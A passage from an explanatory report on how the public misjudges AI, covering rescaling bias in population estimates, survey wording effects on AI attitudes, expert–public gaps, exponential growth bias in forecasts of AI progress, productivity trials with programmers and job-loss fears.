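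If the true share is 1%, the odds are 1/99 and the logit is about −4.60. With a prior of 50%, whose logit is 0, and a γ of 0.5, the perceived logit is half of −4.60, or −2.30, which corresponds to odds of about 0.10 and a share of about 9%. The respondent overstates the share ninefold without any bias specific to the subject. With the same prior and γ, a true 10% becomes 25%, a true 90% becomes 75% and a true 99% becomes 91%.

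Marghetis and colleagues tested the model on 400 Americans, who estimated the size of 24 groups, some politically sensitive and others not, such as people living east of the Mississippi. On average, participants overestimated the size of all 14 groups that make up less than half of the population and underestimated all 10 that make up more. Allowing for rescaling cut the typical error by more than half. People who knew less about politics or were worse with numbers hedged more, which is what we would expect if uncertainty causes the errors. In *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) analysed 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. They found that people made the same errors about how many Americans own a washing machine, and that the model did far better than explanations based on attitudes to particular groups.

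Accounting for rescaling can even reverse the apparent error. In the 2018 study, participants guessed that 73% of American adults had a high school diploma, when the true figure was 88%. But the fitted model predicts that someone who knows the true figure would answer 69%, so participants may have thought diplomas were more common than they were.

Very large overestimates can fit the model too. In YouGov polls, Americans guessed that 30% of adults are gay or lesbian, 29% bisexual and 21% transgender, when the true figures were 3%, 4% and 0.6%. A single setting, with a γ of 0.25 and a prior of 50%, gives 30%, 31% and 22%, though three numbers are easy to fit after the fact. In a 2025 experiment, YouGov reminded some respondents that 3% of adults would be 7.8 million people and 20% would be 52 million. Their guesses were generally lower, which made them more accurate about transgender people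 and gun owners but less accurate about people with pets or cars. The reminder contained no facts about any of these groups, so respondents' original percentages can't have been very firm.

This is the most serious objection to treating an overestimate as a sign of fear. Suppose a pollster finds that people think 15% of workers have lost a job to AI, and the true figure is the 3% in the survey that Fortune published. With a γ of 0.5 and a prior of 50%, the model turns 3% into 15%, so the overestimate is not evidence of fear. To find an error specific to AI, a researcher would also have to ask about an equally rare but less frightening cause of job loss and check whether people overestimate AI's share by more.

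Even for errors about levels, rescaling is only part of the explanation. In experiments reported in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (Kardosh and Sklar, 2026), participants saw sets of Black and White faces. When 45% of the faces were Black, the average estimate was above 50%. Hedging alone should not produce this result, because it cannot push an answer past the prior, and people's prior for a minority should be no higher than 50%. Participants also overestimated a 25% share of Black faces more than a 25% share of White faces. Kardosh and Sklar argue that people notice and remember members of minorities more easily, and that this adds to the effect of rescaling. People might also notice and remember AI harms more easily.

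Rescaling also cannot explain why people get the direction of a change wrong. As long as γ is above zero and the settings are the same for both years, a higher true share always produces a higher answer. The model can still distort the size of a change, turning a fall from 2% to 1% into a fall from 12.5% to 9.1%, which is too large in percentage points and too small as a proportion. With the same settings, it would turn the fall in support for limiting immigration into a smaller fall, from 46% to 42%, but Mastroianni and Dana's respondents perceived a rise. They must have had wrong information about the trend or drawn a wrong conclusion from it.

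Hedging could create a false trend if people are less certain about one date than about another. Suppose a harm affects a constant 1% of people, and γ is 0.5 for the present but only 0.3 for a more distant year. People will then estimate 9% for the present and 20% for the distant year. If the distant year is in the past, the harm will seem to have roughly halved, which is the opposite of pessimism. If it is in the future, people will expect the harm to roughly double. A gloomy forecast about a rare AI harm could therefore come from uncertainty alone.

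### Where these errors should appear in beliefs about AI

Researchers can tell the mechanisms apart in cases where they should produce different errors. If an AI harm is rare but growing and the media report every case, availability should make people overestimate both how common it is and how fast it is growing. Rescaling should make them overestimate how common it is now but still get the direction of change right. Concept change should make them miss some of the growth. A survey about only the present could not separate availability from rescaling, since both should produce an overestimate.

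Other biases apply more narrowly. Exponential growth bias leads people to underestimate a quantity that keeps doubling, and may distort beliefs about the pace of AI. The third-person effect, the belief that media influence other people more than oneself, may distort beliefs about misinformation.

| Mechanism | Predicted direction of error | AI belief where it should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Availability and news selection | Too high for sudden, widely reported events, too low for gradual change | How often AI causes mass layoffs or deepfake scandals, and how much time it saves |
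| Fading of bad memories | The past looks too good, so people see more decline than there was | How trustworthy online information was before chatbots |
| Prevalence-induced concept change | People underestimate both falls and rises | Whether chatbots make fewer errors, and how far AI-written text has spread |
| Rescaling toward the middle | Small shares too high, large shares too low, direction of change usually right | What share of workers have lost a job to AI, and what share of people have ever used it |

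## What does the public say about AI?

In all five surveys that Roser compared, more Americans were negative than positive about AI, although the pollsters worded the question differently. He used only probability samples, because panels that anyone can join sometimes give absurd results. In one such panel, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a random sample the same question.

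### Five surveys of Americans

Three of the five surveys show how much the answer options matter.

| Pollster and dates in 2026 | Adults | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited | 37% equally concerned and excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Gallup and Bentley University, 4–11 May | 3,270 | 39% more harm than good | 52% equal harm and good | 9% more good than harm |
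| Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% more harm than good | Not offered | 34% more good than harm |

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed another 1,320 adults in June and July, and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 in October. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked people to weigh AI's harm against its good, but only Gallup offered a middle answer, which 52% chose. If the two samples held the same views, removing that answer would move 25 of those 52 points to "more good", 16 to "more harm" and 11 to undecided, so people in the middle would lean slightly towards AI's benefits. The negative lead is 30 points in Gallup's survey and 21 in Quinnipiac's, which is still far too large to be chance, but the ratio of negative to positive answers drops from more than four to one to about 1.6 to one.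 This comparison is rough, because the surveys were several weeks apart and Gallup asked what AI does, while Quinnipiac asked what people expected it to do. But it suggests that Pew's ratio of more than five to one makes opinion look more lopsided than it is.

Question wording may also affect how far apart the parties seem. Among Pew's respondents, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, a gap of 7 points. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 points. Republicans may be uneasy about AI without thinking its risks are very serious, though YouGov's use of an opt-in panel could also explain some of the difference between the two gaps.

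Respondents also decide for themselves what "AI" means. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) describes interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. When asked what AI was, most talked about chatbots and often left out search tools or the systems businesses use to make predictions. An answer about AI in general may therefore mainly reflect a person's view of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

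### The trend since 2021

In November 2021, 37% of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI, while 18% were more excited than concerned, according to TechSpot (2026). By June 2026, the concerned share had risen 15 points to 52%, and the excited share had halved.

Pew changed its wording in that time. In 2021 it explained that "artificial intelligence computer programs" learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures, then asked people about them. Those harmless examples may have made people less worried, so part of the rise in concern could come from the change in wording.

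Probably not all of it does. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* gives the share who were more concerned than excited in each age group:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

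Concern jumped by 13 to 16 points in every group between 2022 and 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ipsos, which asks a different question in many countries, also found that the share of respondents who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The countries Ipsos surveys change from year to year, however.

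Since 2023, concern about AI has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64, so the national figure has barely changed. Someone who thinks Americans of all ages have grown steadily more worried since ChatGPT appeared is therefore wrong about the trend.

Gallup's figures also show young adults turning against AI, but opinion among all adults improved before it worsened again. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of adults thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. A journalist could truthfully report either a sharp rise in one year or no real change in three. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, and the last increase was the largest in any age group. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of young adults with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly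 fell from 30% to 20%.

Young adults are more likely than older Americans to have used a chatbot, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for this. Gallup also found that people in every age group felt they knew more about AI than before.

### Where people are more favourable

Pew surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a mix of concern and excitement, with concern most widespread in high-income countries. *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that a median of 37% were more concerned than excited and a median of 41% felt both equally, where the median is the middle value when the countries are ranked. A year earlier, Pew Research Center had reported medians of 34% and 42% for 25 countries. The small rise in concern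 may not reflect a change in opinion, because adding twelve countries can itself move a median.

АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report on the same survey, lists the countries at the extremes. Concern was most common in Australia (53%), the United States and Brazil (both 52%) and Canada (50%). Excited people outnumbered concerned people in Israel, Ghana, Nigeria, South Korea and Bangladesh. But only 10% of people in Bangladesh were mainly excited, so fewer than 10% were mainly concerned and more than 80% gave neither answer.

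Concern outweighed optimism in most of the countries Pew surveyed, but Gallup's survey of 37 countries, run with Microsoft, found much more positive views. Diego-Rosell (2026) concludes in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that optimism outweighs concern. More people expressed positive than negative feelings in 34 of the countries, according to Chalfant (2026) in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that the exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

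Pew and Gallup ask different questions, and their lists of countries may also differ. Pew asks people which of two feelings is stronger, or whether they are equal. Gallup tried a similar choice between "hopeful" and "worried" in its interviews but dropped it because people resisted choosing. One participant in India, for example, was "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Lau and Nugroho explain that Gallup instead asks separate yes-or-no questions about feelings such as happiness and worry.

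That change alone can reverse the result. Imagine 100 people, of whom 50 feel some hope but more worry, 20 feel both equally and 30 feel only hope. On a question like Pew's, worry leads 50 to 30. On separate questions, all 100 report hope and 70 report worry, so hope leads. Gallup also skips these questions for people who have never heard of AI. Microsoft sells AI products, so it has an interest in good news, but separate questions are a sensible way to record mixed feelings.

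In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, almost as many people were nervous about AI as were excited about it, and often the same people were both. Among people under 35, 52% were nervous and 56% were excited, so at least 8% must have been both.

People in some countries are consistently more positive or negative about AI than people elsewhere, whatever the question. Americans and Canadians are among the most pessimistic, and GZERO Media (2026) reports that they were the most negative in a poll on whether AI would make society better or worse. People in Southeast Asia are among the most favourable. In the 2025 Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, which Stanford HAI summarises, respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore were more often excited than nervous. Across all 30 countries, 59% thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks,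 up from 55% a year earlier. Optimism had also grown in some wealthy countries, by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France since 2022.

Brazil is harder to classify. In Pew's survey, half of Brazilians are mainly concerned about AI, but Ipsos finds that Latin Americans are more likely than average to see more benefits than drawbacks. These findings are compatible, since a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still worry mostly about the harm.

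Europeans are less decided about AI than Americans. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) describes a nine-country survey in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI already harms society, compared with 35% in continental Europe. Asked about AI's merits, between 41% and 45% of Germans, French, Poles, Italians and Hungarians gave neutral answers or said they didn't know.

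Online surveys may exaggerate enthusiasm for AI in poorer countries. Stanford HAI warns that the Nigerian respondents in another multi-country survey were disproportionately urban and educated. But sampling is unlikely to explain why Singaporeans are so much more favourable towards AI than Canadians, because both countries are rich and have widespread internet access.

It is also unclear whether using AI makes people like it. Frequent users in Gallup's survey tended to trust AI more and worry about it less, but Diego-Rosell told Gault that the data cannot show which causes which. The mood among young Americans makes it less plausible that experience with AI simply makes people like it. Diego-Rosell also suggested that people who are already anxious about other things may become anxious about AI too, which could help explain the results in Egypt and Palestine.

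### Are the experts right?

Many commentators compare the public with AI experts, who are much more hopeful. The best-known comparison is Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*, published in April 2025. In its 2024 survey, 56% of experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

The gap between experts' and the public's expectations of AI varies by subject. Stanford HAI reports that 84% of experts and 44% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care. The shares were 73% and 23% for how people do their jobs, 69% and 21% for the economy, 18% and 10% for the news people get, and 11% and 9% for elections.

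There are several reasons to doubt that the experts are a reliable standard, so these gaps may not be the public's error.

Pew surveyed 1,013 people in the United States whose work related to AI and who had written or presented work at AI-related conferences in 2023 or 2024. People who think AI will do great harm may be less likely to choose a career in AI, or may leave it. But *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) suggests that some of them may stay in order to steer the technology.

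Many experts also have money at stake. Loakman and Lin found that 31% of AI practitioners, but only 4% of the public, thought companies should be free to train models on copyrighted material without consent. They note that developing products faster may bring practitioners higher pay or quicker promotion. Self-interest can't easily explain the whole pattern in Pew's figures, though, because experts who were talking up their field should have done so for news and elections too. Some members of the public also have money at stake, such as illustrators who fear for their income, and they are no more neutral than engineers with shares in an AI company.

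Experts and the public also see different effects of AI. A researcher whose model writes good code all day sees AI at its best, while a teacher may mostly see homework that AI wrote for pupils. Knowing how a model works is more useful for predicting what it will be able to do than for predicting who will gain from it, because that depends on employers, laws and politics.

More recent evidence suggests that experts are less united than Pew's headline figure implies. In 2025, Loakman and Lin surveyed 76 academics and industry professionals and 212 members of the public. Among the academics and professionals, 46% thought AI's present effect on society was negative and 51% expected its future effect to be negative. At most 49% therefore expected a positive future effect, compared with 56% of Pew's experts. Among respondents from the public, 83% thought the present effect was negative.

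This does not show that experts have changed their minds. With only 76 people, chance could move the 46% figure by about 11 points either way, even if the sample were random. It wasn't random, because Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, social media and personal contacts, and most respondents were European. The members of the public they surveyed were also far more negative than those in any of the representative American surveys, so their methods may have attracted critics of AI among both experts and the public.

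### Which of these answers could be wrong?

Most of these answers are value judgments, such as concern about AI, or forecasts, including the experts' 20-year predictions, so researchers cannot currently score them as errors. Even "AI does more harm than good," which looks more like a factual claim, depends partly on how people weigh the harm against the good.

A few of the questions do have answers that researchers can check. Gallup asked Americans whether AI is worse than people at tasks such as driving a car or giving medical advice. In 2026, they still believed it was worse at every task Gallup had also asked about in 2023. Researchers can compare those beliefs with crash records and medical tests.

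## Do people misjudge how fast AI is improving and how useful it is?

Some measures of AI multiply by a fairly steady factor every year instead of rising by a steady amount. Exponential growth bias makes people underestimate such growth because they extend it in a roughly straight line. There is good evidence that most people, including specialists, have expected too little of AI, but much less evidence that exponential growth bias is the reason.

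### Why people underestimate doubling

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every six months. After three years, it has doubled six times and reached 64. Someone who assumes it will keep gaining 1 every six months, as it did in the first six months, expects it to reach only 7. After one year, the quantity is 4 and their estimate is 3, which is close enough to give them little early warning of the mistake.

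In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed that people underestimate exponential growth. In one task, participants saw a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and estimated its value five years later. Each figure is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. It was not unusual in these experiments for two thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help.

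In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found the same bias in how people estimate interest rates. They used an American survey that asked people how much they would expect to repay in total if they bought $1,000 of furniture in 12 monthly instalments, and what interest rate that implied. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 may call that 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower repays part of the $1,000 every month and so owes only about half of it on average. Most people underestimated the rate, and the more biased households borrowed more and saved less.

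During the COVID-19 pandemic, the bias affected views on policy. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) found that American participants in late March 2020 perceived the growth in infections as closer to a straight line than it was. Telling participants to avoid this mistake raised both their estimates and their support for social distancing.

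### A record of low forecasts

Many forecasts about AI have now come due, so they offer a rough test of whether people misjudge its progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

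| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
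| Share of work tasks done with AI's help (most forecasters) | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| First solution of a famous open problem in mathematics (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts in the table were higher than most people's. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its fast pace, projected that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Earlier forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade earlier than predicted in 2021.

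An error that is large in percentage terms can be small in time. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts the doubling time for AI capabilities at seven months. At that rate, a forecaster who estimates three hours when the correct figure is six is seven months behind. Other errors are large in time too, such as the mathematics forecast, which was about 28 years behind.

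Todd's scorecard is weaker evidence than the number of misses suggests. He chose which forecasts to discuss, and most of them concern the same 18 months, so one unexpected acceleration could have made nearly all of them wrong at once. Forecasters also didn't underestimate everything. Most expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none.

However, the ranking of the groups fits other research. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that experts rated most of the AI developments they were asked about as more likely than the public did, but rated some as much less likely. The experts also disagreed with one another more than members of the public did.

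### How fast has AI improved?

The research group Epoch AI measures AI capabilities with an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*). Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. That score was above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

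On this scale, the best score rose along a fairly straight line until 2024 and then along another about twice as steep, as the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). This is not a smooth exponential curve. Someone who extended the first line would have expected too little progress because the slope changed, not because they misunderstood exponential growth. Whether AI's progress looks exponential depends partly on the measure. The length of task AI can complete has kept doubling, but a test score cannot double once it passes 50%.

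Prices come closer to the textbook case. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. On average, the price of a given level of performance fell 47% a quarter. At that rate, the price falls 13-fold in a year, to about 8% of its starting level (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08).

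At that rate, a dollar buys 13 times as much after one year and 169 times as much after two. Someone who expects the second year to add as much as the first will guess 25 times.

The figure of 13 is an average of quite different rates. Roodman and Bye found that prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. The price of any one level of performance also fell fastest just after a model first reached it, at 75-fold a year, and was falling only 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of 3.23-fold and 24.5-fold a year, from two mathematics tests. A reader commented under Roodman and Bye's article that AI companies lose money, so part of the fall may come from investors subsidising users.

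Doing well on tests is also different from doing a job. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Epoch AI had given six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that they could not yet automate that work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Epoch AI tried again in November with Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four others. None met its standard for an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index, according to its *Our latest work*. By this measure, people who say that AI can't yet do an office worker's whole job are right, even if they know little about benchmarks.

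### Is exponential growth bias the cause?

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* suggests that AI may be another case of people failing to understand exponential growth. This is plausible, but it is not an experimental result.

Todd's account of his own errors only partly supports it. He had not fully appreciated that a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, an error close to exponential growth bias. But he also says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. If the new rate is twice the old, such a forecast predicts only 75% of the gain (1.5 ÷ 2), even if the forecaster's arithmetic is perfect. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts became more accurate, so we can't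 tell from his record which mistake mattered more.

It is also odd that superforecasters did about as badly as the public, since they are practised at working with numbers. They may still have the bias, because Wagenaar and Sagaria found that explaining it to people did not remove it. Or they may have based their forecasts on how rarely technologies improve this quickly, which is usually sensible but would have misled them here.

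The public could expect too little of AI for simpler reasons. Many people have barely used it. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled, but people who have used AI may still be judging it by an outdated model. For example, according to Epoch AI, American adults correctly identify images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, close to the 50% they would get by guessing. People who learned to spot AI images from the early models may overestimate how well they can spot newer ones.

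Experience with AI can go out of date within months. Mantell and Stewart report that in half a year, the best models went from struggling to beat Slay the Spire, a difficult strategy video game, to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

Out-of-date experience and exponential growth bias can lead to almost the same forecast. Suppose AI's ability at some task is 1 today and doubles every six months. Ann knows today's level and correctly expects a gain of 1 in the next six months, but she assumes the gain will stay the same in every later six-month period, so she expects a level of 7 in three years. Ben understands doubling but last tried AI 18 months ago, when its level was 1/8. He thinks it is still 1/8 today and correctly multiplies by 64 for the next six doublings, so he expects 8. The true answer is 64. A pollster who asked only about the future would think Ann and Ben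 had made the same mistake.

Pollsters ask how people feel about AI far more often than they ask what people think it can do. The closest thing to a test of whether people misjudge AI's progress is Gallup's finding that Americans still consider AI worse than people at every task Gallup first asked about in 2023. This is weak evidence because it concerns AI's present level. A respondent could believe that AI has improved enormously at giving medical advice and still rank it below a doctor. Respondents must also decide for themselves which AI and which doctor to compare.

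A better survey would show half of its respondents past figures for a trend, such as the price of using AI to reach a fixed score on a test, and ask everyone to estimate the present and future figures. If those who saw the past figures still guessed far too little change, exponential growth bias would be a good explanation. If seeing the figures removed most of the error, unfamiliarity with AI or experience with older systems would be a better one. The cause of the public's low expectations will remain unknown until researchers run a survey like this.

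### Do users know how much AI helps them?

People who use AI every day are much less likely to have an outdated view of it, and many say it helps them a great deal. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, or about a sixth of a 42-hour week. They said they mostly used the saved time to do more research.

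Their hopes for the future are higher still. In *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), 98% of the academic scientists who answered the survey expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. These scientists had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they probably liked AI more than their colleagues did. Researchers at Google worked on the first study and researchers at OpenAI on the second, and both companies sell AI to scientists. A bigger problem is that the studies measured what users think they have saved and what they expect, rather than actual benefits.

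A 2025 experiment shows how wrong users can be about how useful AI is. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced programmers who contributed to large open-source software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

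| For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the study | 76 minutes |
| Economists' forecast | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

In one study, AI slowed programmers down by 19%, but even afterwards they believed it had saved them 20% of their time. They had reported their own times for each task, so they knew how long the work took with AI, but they could not see how long the same task would have taken without it. The error resembles misperceiving a trend, because in both cases people have to compare something in front of them with something they can only imagine or remember.

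The slowdown result is now out of date. The programmers used models from early 2025 and knew their projects extremely well, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned at the time that the result did not show that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would fail to help the same people.

The follow-up, which began in August 2025, points towards a speedup. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten programmers from the original study (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for 47 new ones (15% less to 9% more), so both estimates are compatible with no effect. The real speedup was probably larger than these estimates. Some programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back some tasks for the same reason. One reported avoiding tasks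 that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The experiment therefore tended to miss the cases where AI would have helped most. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

METR concluded that the data are very weak evidence about how much the speedup has grown. So the 2025 trial remains good evidence that users can misjudge the benefit, but it can't show that users in late 2026 still overestimate it.

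Researchers can avoid this problem by giving everyone AI and comparing one model with another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is a large gain, but on a single task, and the comparison doesn't show how people would have done without AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such measurements are also becoming harder to keep up to date.

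Even an accurate impression of one task can mislead people about the whole job. Suppose a programmer spends 40% of the week writing code, and AI doubles the speed of that part. The week's work now takes 20% less time, but the programmer might overestimate the saving after seeing code written twice as fast. If checking the new code takes longer than before, the saving is even smaller.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used data on 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but software output did not rise to match. With AI agents, code reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

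Scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues described a similar bottleneck, with a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to check AI's output. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less in the laboratory. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the kinds of task AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery. So even if a scientist does save seven hours a week, they could make discoveries only slightly faster.

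### Underestimating AI is not the same as gloom

People who underestimate AI's pace are likely to underrate both its benefits and its risks. Someone who thinks AI is only as capable as it was two years ago will probably underrate how well it could help a doctor read a scan and how well it could help a criminal break into the hospital's computers. A pessimist, by contrast, underrates the benefits and overrates the risks. Researchers could tell the two apart by scoring each person's beliefs about both benefits and risks. Asking about benefits alone wouldn't work, because both people would give answers that are too low.

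Correcting beliefs about the pace of AI might therefore make people more worried. This happened with COVID-19, when people who understood the growth of infections better became more willing to accept restrictions. Kestin and Soares provide a loose parallel. They surveyed 89 people before and after a public event at Harvard about the danger of AI. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster rose by 12 percentage points. But the main speaker argued that AI is extremely dangerous, so the rise may reflect persuasion more than a better grasp of how fast AI is improving.

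People could also overcorrect. Someone who learns that the price of achieving a given test score with AI has fallen 169-fold in two years may conclude that AI has become 169 times as useful. But AI's benefits also depend on slower processes, such as laboratory work and code review. A person who expects little from AI for the wrong reasons may still be roughly right about its economic benefits so far.

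## Are fears about jobs ahead of the evidence?

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In 2026, Pew asked about the next 20 years and Gallup about the next ten. In *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026), Verasight asked 1,000 people about the stronger claim that losses would be widespread. Reuters/Ipsos asked 4,531 adults about their own households.

| Poll in 2026 | Belief or worry | Share who hold it | Earlier share |
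|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | AI will lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years | 71% | 64% in 2024 |
| Gallup, May | AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years | 79% | 73% in 2025 |
| Verasight, May | AI will cause widespread job losses within ten years | 68% | None |
| Reuters, June | AI could put someone in the household out of work | 53% | None |

The change is largest among young adults. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expect fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. In Gallup's, it rose from 62% to 75% in one year. Gallup also found a nine-point rise, to 84%, among people aged 45 to 59. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans were worried for their household. Of all respondents, 37% were not worried and 10% were unsure or did not answer (Konduparty, 2026).

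Researchers cannot yet score these long forecasts and worries. A better test would ask people for a number and a nearer date.

### A one-in-five chance

In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed 25,146 American workers in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026. They asked workers how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to lose their job to generative AI in the next two years. The average answer was 20%, which is 10.6% a year if the risk is the same in both years (1 − √0.8).

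They then looked for signs that people were already losing jobs to AI. They gave 85 groups of occupations an AI exposure score, based on how many of their tasks a language model could do in half the time, and used the score to predict how many workers in each group use AI. They used a method called difference-in-differences to check whether high-exposure occupations changed more than low-exposure ones after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This comparison removes the effect of anything that affects all occupations equally, such as a recession.

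| Outcome | Estimated effect of ten points more predicted AI use | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Job postings, up to February 2025 | 2.7% fewer | 8% fewer to 3% more |
| Share of workers who become unemployed each month, up to November 2025 | 0.14 points higher | 0.10 points lower to 0.37 points higher |

Both estimates point towards harm, but either could be due to chance. Hartley and colleagues conclude that workers' fears "are not borne out".

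### What the average hides

The March 2026 wave was the only one in which all workers were asked about job loss. The first wave did not include the question, and in the next four it went only to people who used AI at work. The figure for non-users therefore comes from a single wave.

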